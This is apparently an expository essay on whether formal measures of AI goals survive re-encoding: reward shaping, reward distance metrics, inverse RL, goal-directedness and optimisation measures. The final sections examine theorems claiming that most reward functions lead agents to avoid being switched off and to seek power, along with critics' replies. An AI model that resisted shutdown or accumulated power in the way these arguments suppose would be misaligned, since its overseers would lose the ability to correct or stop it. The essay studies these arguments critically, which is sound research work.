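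1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Now list the same outcomes with two losses after each win:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

Subtracting the first loss in each group from the win before it gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original sum, or about 0.35. Someone who judges a gamble by its expected winnings would pay 50 cents for a ticket under the first ordering but not under the second, though the game is the same.

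Reordering the terms can produce any total. The wins alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. To get a total of 0, we can add wins until the sum is above 0, then losses until it is below 0, and repeat. This begins 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/6 − 1/8, which is about −0.04, and the next term is +1/3. The terms keep shrinking, so the sum overshoots 0 by less and less. A series is called *conditionally convergent* if it has a finite sum in one order but would add up to infinity with all its terms made positive.

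A player receives only one payoff, and writing the rules on cards and shuffling them doesn't change the game, so the order of the tosses is a weak reason to favour ln 2, even if it may seem the natural order. *Strong and Weak Expectations* (Easwaran 2008) gives a better reason. If someone plays the game many times, the average payoff is very likely to be close to ln 2, however the outcomes are listed. But if the player continues forever, the average will repeatedly move far from ln 2, because a sufficiently extreme payoff can outweigh all the earlier ones. It is also less clear why the average over many games should matter to someone who plays only once.

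A stricter solution is to use expected payoffs only when the series is *absolutely convergent*, meaning that its terms would still have a finite sum if the negative ones were made positive. The order of the terms then doesn't affect the sum, because for any chosen error, the terms after some point total less than that error even when all are made positive, and every reordering eventually includes all the terms before that point.

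The drawback is that many gambles have no expected value. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing the Pasadena game leaves a gamble without one. Nover and Hájek also describe the Altadena game, which pays a dollar more than the Pasadena game however the coin lands. It is plainly better, but someone who compares only expected values cannot rank it higher. A separate rule of choosing whatever pays more in every case would settle this comparison, but not the choice between the Pasadena game and a sure 50 cents.

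Bounded utility guarantees absolute convergence for every gamble. If every outcome's utility lies between −*B* and *B*, the absolute values of the terms add up to at most *B*, because the probabilities add up to 1. AIXI avoids the problem because its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and it discounts later ones. Without a bound, a universal prior would make the problem worse, because a short program can describe a payoff far larger than 2 to the power of the program's length. Such a payoff outweighs the hypothesis's low prior weight, so the terms of the sum need not even shrink.

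If utility is bounded, making a very large benefit even larger adds almost no utility. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 100 and an agent is certain of 99. It will reject any gamble with more than a 1% chance of ending at 0, however many lives the gamble might otherwise save. Someone who thinks that saving twice as many lives is always twice as good cannot accept any bound. The requirement of convergence also doesn't determine how quickly utility levels off, so anyone who accepts a bound has to decide that separately.

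## When do two reward functions describe the same goal?

The zero point and units of utility are arbitrary. Suppose an agent values tea at 0, coffee at 1 and hot chocolate at 3. It will give up a guaranteed coffee for a gamble between hot chocolate and tea only if the chance of hot chocolate is above 1/3. Doubling every number and adding 10 gives 10, 12 and 16, and the threshold is still (12 − 10)/(16 − 10) = 1/3. Squaring the original numbers gives 0, 1 and 9, which keeps the order of the drinks but lowers the threshold to 1/9.

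John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that two utility functions give the same preferences between all gambles exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Utility is therefore measured on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. Reward functions allow more freedom because the same total can be spread over many steps in different ways.

### Potential shaping

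Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0 for going from A to B and 1 for going from B to the end. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, its return (the discounted sum of its rewards) from A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Now give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and change the reward for going from *s* to *s*′ to

*R*′ = *R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

If Φ(B) = 5 and Φ is 0 elsewhere, the first reward becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the second becomes 1 − 5 = −4. The return from A is still 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, because the 5 subtracted when the agent leaves B is discounted by one step and cancels the 4.5 added when it reaches B.

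The same happens on any path, because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure with the same discount. Only the starting state's potential is left, so shaping lowers the return of every path from that state by that amount. Engineers use shaping to speed up training, since an agent that gets some reward at B doesn't have to find the end by chance. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

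Shaping is closely related to the freedom in utility. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat the return as the utility of a whole trajectory. They prove that multiplying this utility by a positive number and adding a constant corresponds exactly to multiplying the rewards by a positive number and shaping them with a potential that is the same in every starting state. (Rewards for steps that can never occur may also change freely.)

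However, adding a constant to every reward can change which action is best. Suppose an agent at B can leave for a reward of 1, which ends the interaction, or stay for 0 per step. It should leave. If we add 1 to every reward, leaving gives 2, but staying forever gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so it should stay. Adding 1 to every reward amounts to shaping with a potential of −10 in every state, including terminal states. Potential shaping rules this out by requiring a potential of 0 in terminal states.

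### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Developers often train a system to learn a reward function from human choices or demonstrations, and they need to know how close the learned function is to the one they intended. The most obvious measure, the straight-line distance between the two lists of rewards, depends on the encoding.

If B also has a second exit with a reward of 0, the rewards for reaching B, taking the first exit and taking the second are (0, 1, 0). The shaping above changes them to (4.5, −4, −5), which is about 8.4 away, without changing the goal. The rewards (0, −1, 0) are only 2 away from the original, yet they make the second exit better than the first. Multiplying (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) by 0.01 shrinks the distance between them to 0.02, but the goals remain just as opposed.

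A better measure should give equivalent reward functions a distance of zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this calls for a pseudometric, a kind of distance that can be zero between two different things. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced one called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward with

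*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)],

where E is an average over an action *A* and states *S* and *S*′, all drawn at random. Shaping adds the same potentials to the average with opposite signs, so they cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect anticorrelation. Correlation ignores positive scaling and shifts, so EPIC does too.

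Because EPIC draws states independently, it includes steps that the environment does not allow, such as jumping straight from A to the end. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC therefore evaluates a learned reward function outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of pseudometrics that takes the environment into account and ignores one more difference between reward functions. If an action has a random result, only its expected reward affects how good a policy is, so a lever that always gives a reward of 1 is equivalent to one that gives 2 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if tails. Moving reward between possible results in this way is called redistribution. In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when shaping,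 positive scaling and redistribution can turn one into the other.

A STARC metric works in three steps:

1. Choose any fixed policy, and let *V*(*s*) be its expected return from state *s*. Replace each reward with the expected value of *R* − *V*(*s*) + γ*V*(*s*′).
2. Divide the resulting list by its length, or by some other measure of its size.
3. Measure the distance between the two lists.

Suppose the fixed policy in the example chooses between the two exits by tossing a coin. With the original rewards, *V*(B) is 0.5 and *V*(A) is 0.45, so step 1 gives (0, 0.5, −0.5). With the shaped rewards, *V*(B) is −4.5 and *V*(A) is still 0.45. Step 1 gives the same list, so the distance is now 0. For the opposed rewards (0, −1, 0), step 1 gives (0, −0.5, 0.5), and after step 2 their distance from the original rewards is 2, the largest possible.

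### What STARC proves about regret

Let *J*<sub>1</sub>(π) and *J*<sub>2</sub>(π) be the expected returns of policy π under reward functions *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>. Suppose *R*<sub>1</sub> is the true goal, but someone uses *R*<sub>2</sub> and switches from policy π<sub>1</sub> to a policy π<sub>2</sub> that scores at least as well on it. The loss, or regret, is *J*<sub>1</sub>(π<sub>1</sub>) − *J*<sub>1</sub>(π<sub>2</sub>). Skalse and colleagues prove that for every STARC metric *d* there is a constant *U* such that

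*J*<sub>1</sub>(π<sub>1</sub>) − *J*<sub>1</sub>(π<sub>2</sub>) ≤ *U* × (max *J*<sub>1</sub> − min *J*<sub>1</sub>) × *d*(*R*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub>).

A lower bound of the same form also holds for the worst pair of policies. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for the worst-case regret to be small relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve.

EPIC's bound uses the size of *R*<sub>1</sub> instead of this range, so it depends on the encoding. Shaping the rewards in the example increases this size from 1 to 7.8, which loosens the bound, even though the achievable returns from A still range from 0 to 0.9.

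The fixed policy and the measures of size and distance in STARC are conventions too. Any two pseudometrics that satisfy both bounds agree up to constant factors, which limits the effect of these choices, but they still matter in practice. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC metric with the same measures of size and distance. Different measures raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while another choice lowered EPIC's to 0.052.

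Estimating the distance from samples can also break exact invariance. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0, probably because the estimate adds up absolute values, which makes all the noise positive. The ranking was still right, with the negated reward function furthest away at 1.71.

### Which differences matter depends on the use

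Equal rankings of policies are only one standard of equivalence. The results of Skalse and colleagues give a different set of admissible re-encodings for each use of a reward function, assuming that the environment stays the same:

| What someone needs from the reward function | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Preferences between gambles on whole trajectories | Positive scaling, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
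| The ranking of all policies | Positive scaling, any shaping, and redistribution |
| The set of optimal policies | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |

The last row allows many changes to a reward function. Suppose three exits give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. Swapping the last two rewards leaves the best exit unchanged, so an ideal agent would behave the same way. But Skalse and colleagues note that training often fails to find the best policy. After the swap, an agent that never discovered the first exit would choose the third, originally worth 0, over the second, originally worth 0.9. It may therefore be safer to preserve the whole ranking.

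Reward functions must meet a stricter standard of equivalence if the environment can change. Consider a lever that gives a reward of 1,000 if a fair coin lands heads and −1,000 if it lands tails. It is equivalent by redistribution to a lever that always gives 0, because both have an expected reward of 0. If the coin in a new environment lands heads 51% of the time, the first lever's expected reward rises to 20 while the second's stays at 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on an action's result as well as the action itself, redistribution in the old environment can produce any expected rewards in the new one wherever the probabilities have changed. So if we can't tell from the data which of these redistributed rewards is correct, the data give no guarantee about behaviour after such a change. Shaping and positive scaling, however, preserve optimal policies in every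 environment.

The data also determine how much of the reward function anyone can recover. People who make mistakes can reveal more about their reward function than people who never do. In a common model of noisy choice, someone picks the better of two trajectories 73% of the time if their returns differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. The error rate therefore reveals how much the returns differ, while perfect choices reveal only which trajectory is better. This advantage requires unlimited data and people whose mistakes follow the model exactly.

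*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) compares a reward function directly with a person's rankings. Its measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Suppose a reward function gives a safe drive 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 4, so it ranks above staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs. If the rankings agree on the other five, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

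Muslimani and colleagues prove that positive scaling never changes the coefficient, and that shaping is guaranteed to leave it unchanged if and only if both options in every comparison have the same distribution of starting states. The first example shows why this condition is needed. Shaping leaves the return from A at 0.9 but lowers the return from B from 1 to −4, which reverses a comparison between the two. In a study, 11 practitioners chose the better of two reward functions 65% of the time when they saw only the functions and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient.

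### Can a goal be read off behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what someone does, usually assuming that they act optimally apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer can learn the policy *p*(*R*), but not *p* and *R* separately.

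Suppose a chess player leaves the queen where the opponent can take it. The player may have wanted to win and made a mistake, or wanted to lose and played well. Watching more games doesn't settle this, because for any reward function, some planner would turn it into the observed policy. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. The ambiguity from shaping is harmless, but this one could lead an AI assistant to help the player lose.

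Perhaps the simplest pair is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does

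Any pair that fits the policy contains enough information to compute it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. These three pairs add only a few instructions to a description of the policy, so they are close to the minimum complexity.

The intended pair probably takes more to describe, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human preferences would have to include how far each of these prices was from what the person really wanted. People also disagree about what is rational, and change their minds when someone argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture.

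Negating both the planner and the reward function in the intended pair provably gives a pair of similar complexity. The new planner does with any reward function what the old planner did with the negative of that function, so the behaviour is the same but the inferred goal is the opposite.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the programming language. They acknowledge that the intended pair could have a one-bit program in a contrived language. Their proofs therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as negating a planner or applying it to a reward function add at most *c* bits, where *c* seems intuitively small.

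Critics reply that the same argument would show that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics. The history of the universe follows from its laws and initial conditions, but one could also invent a "law" that ignores the initial conditions and lists the whole history. This "law" is not simpler than the real ones, because the shortest way to describe the history is probably to state the real laws and initial conditions and derive the rest from them. Likewise, if a real planner and a real reward function produce human behaviour, its shortest description may contain them. A defender can answer that brains may not contain anything like a single reward function, in which case the shortest description of behaviour may not include one.

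Even if the critics are right, the negated pair remains a problem. If negation adds 10 bits to a description, a universal prior makes the intended pair about 1,000 times as likely as the negated one. But engineers often write goals as losses to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, and a language built around minimising could reverse those odds, so something other than simplicity has to determine the sign of the reward.

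Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that don't come from observing behaviour. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. Asking for preferences directly still requires such assumptions, and with language models the answers can also depend on how the question is encoded.

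Irrational behaviour can even reveal more about a person's rewards than rational behaviour, but only to an observer who knows how the person is irrational. In a simulation in *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person always takes a detour to the larger of two rewards, which reveals little about the smaller one. A short-sighted person goes for the smaller reward whenever it isn't zero, so their choice shows whether it is zero. But knowing the type of irrationality isn't always enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when agents discount the future hyperbolically, as people seem to, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the correct optimal policy.

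### Agents and devices

One can also ask whether a system has goals at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this idea into a comparison between two explanations of a system's behaviour. A *device* responds to its inputs by a direct rule, while an *agent* chooses actions that serve a goal, with occasional errors. They give each explanation a prior probability of 1/2 and update on the observed behaviour.

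They tested this in a grid world where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. The devices' rules could use only the triangle's last action and the contents of the cell in front of it. Each agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. The odds were about 940 to 1 that the triangle was an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon, and hundreds of millions to 1 that it was a device when it ran in circles.

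Multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number doesn't change these odds, because the best actions stay the same. Consistently renaming the colours or directions doesn't change them either, because the test treats all four goals alike and all four actions alike.

Changing the variables can reverse the result. If the devices' inputs included the direction of the quickest route to the magenta balloon, the rule "go that way" would predict the direct route about as well as the goal does. The result also depends on which goals the agent is allowed to have. On one trip, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation beat an agent with a fixed goal by a factor of about a trillion, but lost to an agent that could switch goals by a factor of hundreds of trillions.

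Orseau and colleagues also describe a version with a universal prior over all computable devices. This prior includes a device that contains an interpreter for agents, so any agent can be described as a device with *c* extra bits, the length of the interpreter. The odds in favour of agency can then never exceed 2<sup>*c*</sup> to 1, however purposeful the behaviour. On a reference machine where the interpreter takes one bit, no system could have more than a 2/3 probability of being an agent. A prior that also penalises computing time weakens this limit, but then everything may look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a larger penalty on complex goals. Their paper's subtitle calls the definition "relative", and they accept that the result depends on the observer.

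### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build a numerical measure, MEG, on the same idea from Dennett. For a given utility function, it works as follows:

1. For each level of expected utility that some policy can achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
2. Of these policies, choose the one that best predicts the system's behaviour.
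3. Calculate how much better it predicts than choosing uniformly at random, as a difference in average log-probability.

Suppose a mouse can move towards some cheese or away from it, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is −0.50. The average for random choice is −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

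A simpler method would fix in advance how strongly utility affects the predicted choices. Doubling the utility of cheese would then make the same mouse look more goal-directed. MEG avoids this by considering every level of competence, so rescaling the utility function produces the same set of policies. For the same reason, shaping that adds the same amount to every policy's expected utility makes no difference.

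MEG also stays the same when the utility function is multiplied by a negative number. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistently bad performance is no more likely to be an accident than consistently good performance. They mention that one could make the score negative when a policy does worse than random. As defined, MEG measures how strongly behaviour is related to an outcome, but not whether the system seeks or avoids it.

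Renaming the actions doesn't affect the score, but changing which behaviours count as separate actions can. Suppose we count three speeds of moving away from the cheese as separate actions, but count moving towards it as one. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese behaves as before, but it now has four options instead of two, so its score doubles from ln 2 (0.69) to ln 4 (1.39).

The choice of outcomes has an even larger effect. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say it wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A system's score can also be misleadingly low if the system pursues something that nobody thought to measure. They therefore treat MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables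 provides, so a low score doesn't show that a system lacks goals.

One theorem limits this dependence. If a decision affects a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. For example, a system that pursues a goal for next week must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's variables, provided that it affects next week only through them.

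### Goals under a changed world model

Variables can also change because an agent learns that its model of the world is wrong. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its utility function may no longer apply to anything.

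An agent like AIXI avoids this problem because its goal concerns only the rewards it perceives. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the outside world, and an agent may try to manipulate a signal that only represents it.

De Blanc instead translates the goal. A map φ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old model. The utility of a new state is the expected value of the old utility function *U* under that distribution. The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. De Blanc looks for φ and a map in the other direction that let each model reproduce, as closely as possible, the other's predictions about the effects of actions and the agent's observations.

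In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can tell when it is at either end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation found in ten runs maps each end to the corresponding end and splits the new middle cell about equally between the two old middle cells. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

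The method only works for models that have finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and de Blanc calls it ad hoc and impractical for large models. Later research on natural latents looks for variables that different models of the same world would share.

Ignoring the names of states can also lose part of the goal. Imagine an agent that wants a hidden coin to show heads and knows it already does. The agent can turn the coin over but never look at it. Swapping the names "heads" and "tails" leaves every prediction about actions and observations unchanged, so de Blanc's criterion rates the correct translation and the swapped one equally. But with the swapped translation, the agent turns the coin over and ends up with tails. To rule out the swap, the translation would also have to preserve the agent's belief about which side is up now.

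## What happens when the same outcomes are divided more finely?

De Blanc's corridor went from four cells to five because the agent had learned something, but a list of outcomes can also grow without anyone learning anything. Losing at chess is one outcome if we record only the result, and it might be nine if we also record how the player lost. A division of the possibilities into cases is called a partition. Any formalism that counts cases, or treats them all as equally likely, can give a different answer when the partition changes.

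### Optimisation in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of optimisation in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent reached. If a player comes first out of eight in a tournament, the share is 1/8, which gives 3 bits. For second place, the share is 2/8, which gives 2 bits.

The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so replacing the utilities 1, 2, 3 with 1, 4, 9 makes no difference. But dividing an outcome more finely can change the result, even when the player has played the same games. If someone records last place as nine separate outcomes, one for each possible score, there are now 16 outcomes, and coming first counts as 4 bits. If they divide first place into nine equally good outcomes instead, coming first counts as −log<sub>2</sub>(9/16), or about 0.83 bits.

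Yudkowsky allowed for weighting the outcomes instead of counting them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) does this explicitly with a default distribution, the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. The score becomes −log<sub>2</sub> of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. If each place has a default probability of 1/8, dividing last place into nine outcomes divides its 1/8 among them, and coming first is still worth 3 bits. The partition no longer matters because the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole.

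The score depends instead on the baseline. If the baseline is a random entrant, winning is worth 3 bits, but if it is the same player on an average day, who wins half the time, winning is worth 1 bit. A commenter on the essay points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argues that finding the right baseline distribution is more or less the whole problem. Yudkowsky reads the score as measuring how surprising the outcome would be if no optimiser were present. The baseline then depends on the observer's beliefs, so two observers can give the same act different scores.

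The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring each utility from the worst outcome, then asking what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. With four equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best one accounts for 3/6 of the total, which gives 1 bit. Now add an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero. The share becomes 1,003/4,006 and the score rises to about 2 bits, although nothing that could happen has changed. The essay rejects the measure for this sensitivity. (It expects the score to fall towards zero, but by its own definition the score approaches the version that uses only the order.)

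### Why relative entropy survives

Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, suggested a measure that uses utilities and avoids this problem. It asks how far one would have to move the default distribution to reach an expected utility at least as high as the agent's. The distance is relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions *P* and *Q* it is

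*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub>(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

Garrabrant takes *P* to be the default. If an agent raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, the score is 0.5 log<sub>2</sub>(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log<sub>2</sub>(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. Dividing failure into nine equally likely kinds divides both of its probabilities by nine. Each ratio is still 0.5/0.1, so the nine new terms add up to the old one and the score stays the same. The order of *P* and *Q* is a convention, but it affects the score. If success becomes certain, Garrabrant's order gives an infinite score, while the reverse order gives 1 bit.

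Ordinary entropy, −Σ *P* log<sub>2</sub> *P*, has no second distribution to cancel the effect of the partition. The problem is worse for continuous variables, where the sum becomes an integral over a probability density. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles with sides equally likely to be any length up to 1 metre, and someone adjusts it so that the sides are equally likely to be any length up to 25 centimetres.

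| Variable | Entropy before | Entropy after | Drop | Relative entropy of the new distribution from the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side in metres | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Side in centimetres | 6.64 | 4.64 | 2 | 2 |
| Area in square metres | −0.44 | −4.44 | 4 | 2 |

Changing units adds the same constant to both entropies, so the drop stays the same. Switching from side to area stretches some parts of the scale more than others, and the drop doubles. Relative entropy stays at 2 bits because, at each point, the stretching multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

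### A code can carry a goal

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth argues that to optimise a system is to reduce the number of bits needed to describe it in a particular code. An efficient code gives an outcome with probability *P* a description of −log<sub>2</sub> *P* bits. For any utility function *u* on a finite set of outcomes, one can choose

*P*(*x*) = 2<sup>α*u*(*x*)</sup>/*Z*,

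where α is any positive number and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of *x* then takes log<sub>2</sub> *Z* − α*u*(*x*) bits, so minimising its expected length is the same as maximising expected utility.

In the previous section's example, tea is worth 0, coffee 1 and hot chocolate 3. With α = 1, their probabilities are 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11, and their descriptions take 3.46, 2.46 and 0.46 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. If we divide tea into nine kinds that are all worth 0, *Z* rises from 11 to 19 and every description gets 0.79 bits longer, but the agent's choices stay the same.

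The re-encoding preserves the agent's preferences, but it changes the model of the world that the agent supposedly aims at. Wentworth splits the expected description length into the entropy of the world and its relative entropy from *P*, and when the entropy is fixed, he interprets the agent as trying to make the world look like *P*. Before we divided the tea, *P* gave hot chocolate a probability of 73%. Afterwards it gives it 42%.

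The code therefore has a different status here from the reference machine in a definition of simplicity. If we swap the descriptions of tea and hot chocolate, an agent that minimises description length will pursue tea. Changing the code changes the goal, so it is not an admissible re-encoding. The phrase "optimisers make the world compressible" is therefore empty unless the code is specified, since any outcome has a short description in some code.

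Specifying an exact real number takes infinitely many bits. Wentworth handles this in the comments by describing numbers to a fixed precision and comparing only differences in description length, so that the infinite part cancels. This works if everyone rounds the same variable, but rounding a tile's side to equal steps divides the outcomes differently from rounding its area to equal steps.

The bits don't measure an amount of optimisation either. With α = 2, each unit of utility saves two bits instead of one, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that rescaling the utilities rescales the supposed optimisation power by the same factor. Adding a fact about the agent can give the exchange rate a meaning. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) treats the resources used to make a decision as an information cost, which the agent trades off against utility.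 The rate then describes how heavily thinking counts against utility for that agent.

### Why most reward functions favour staying on

Counting also underlies the best-known mathematical argument that AI systems will tend to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in finite environments where each state has a reward. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and can either switch itself off for good or stay on and then settle in room A or room B. We can assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states in six ways. Switching off is best in two of them and staying on is best in four.

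The general argument doesn't depend on those numbers:

1. Take any reward function for which switching off is strictly best.
2. Swap the rewards of the off state and room A.
3. Room A now has the highest reward, so staying on is strictly best.
4. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour staying on as favour switching off.

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by reassigning its rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues prove that one action is optimal for at least as many members of every orbit as another if the futures open to the first contain a relabelled copy of the futures open to the second, and if certain conditions on how the agent can reach those futures hold. They define a state's power as the average reward an optimal agent could get from that state onward, over some distribution of reward functions.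 If each reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. The state from which the agent can pick a room has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

The orbit result is invariant in several ways. It doesn't matter what the states are called or which rewards one starts with, and multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them changes nothing. It does depend on which states there are, as the same example shows when the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1:

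| How the final states are described | Chance that switching off is best |
|---|---|
| One off state, two rooms | 33% |
| One off state, rooms merged into one | 50% |
| Nine off states, and the agent chooses which | 82% |
| Nine off states, and chance decides which | 26% |

Dividing the off state can therefore make the agent either more or less likely to switch off. If the agent can choose among the nine off states, one of them is likely to have the highest reward. If the off state is picked at random, switching off yields the average of nine rewards, which is seldom higher than the better of the two rewards available by staying on.

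### Is the list of states a matter of choice?

Critics objected that someone could describe any state as a million states that merely look alike. In another objection, a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, every history leads to a different state, every path branches equally, and all states have the same power.

Turner replied in *MDPs are not subjective* that the agent's design determines how finely outcomes are divided. A program that plays Pac-Man receives a screen as input. If being caught by the red ghost always produces the same game-over screen, then the claim that there are 5 googolplex game-over states is false. Turner accepts that if the agent's reward function could distinguish that many, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

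This answers the charge of subjectivity for any particular agent, but the result still depends on details of the input format. If two agents faced the same game but one also received a log of its past moves, the theorem would give different predictions for them. This difference would be sensible only if training were as likely to produce a reward for some odd string in the log as a reward for winning. The input format determines which reward functions are possible, but not how probable each one is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they count all members of an orbit equally, while some may be more likely in practice.

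Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, applies the same counting to a case where Dreamland replaces the off state. Dreamland is a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, each linked to something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders can accept this, but then the danger has an easy solution. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them about equally. But then they have given up counting each state separately, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid being switched off.

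Dreamland actually changes the environment, so a different answer there is not in itself a failure of invariance. The second horn is stronger because it shows that the count is informative only if the agent's rewards vary about as much among the states within a group as between groups, and no theorem about the shape of the environment can establish that.

An action that leads to more power can also be less likely to be optimal, even when the description doesn't change. In an example from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is twice as likely to be optimal. Turner calls seeking power in such cases a detour. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals,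 but doubts that the idea has much predictive value, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power.

### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the claim with probabilities over desires instead of orbits. Gallow gives each *world*, a complete way things might turn out, a random value, independent of the others and with the same symmetric spread around the same average. In a single choice between any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, so there is no general bias towards survival or resources.

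Gallow does find three weaker biases. The agent tends to keep its current desires, favour acts that leave less to chance, and favour acts that allow more choices later. The third bias is closest to the result of Turner and colleagues, but it is not a bias towards staying alive. For example, an agent might choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death, after which a survivor gets the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent that picks a plan at the start and has random desires will probably play.

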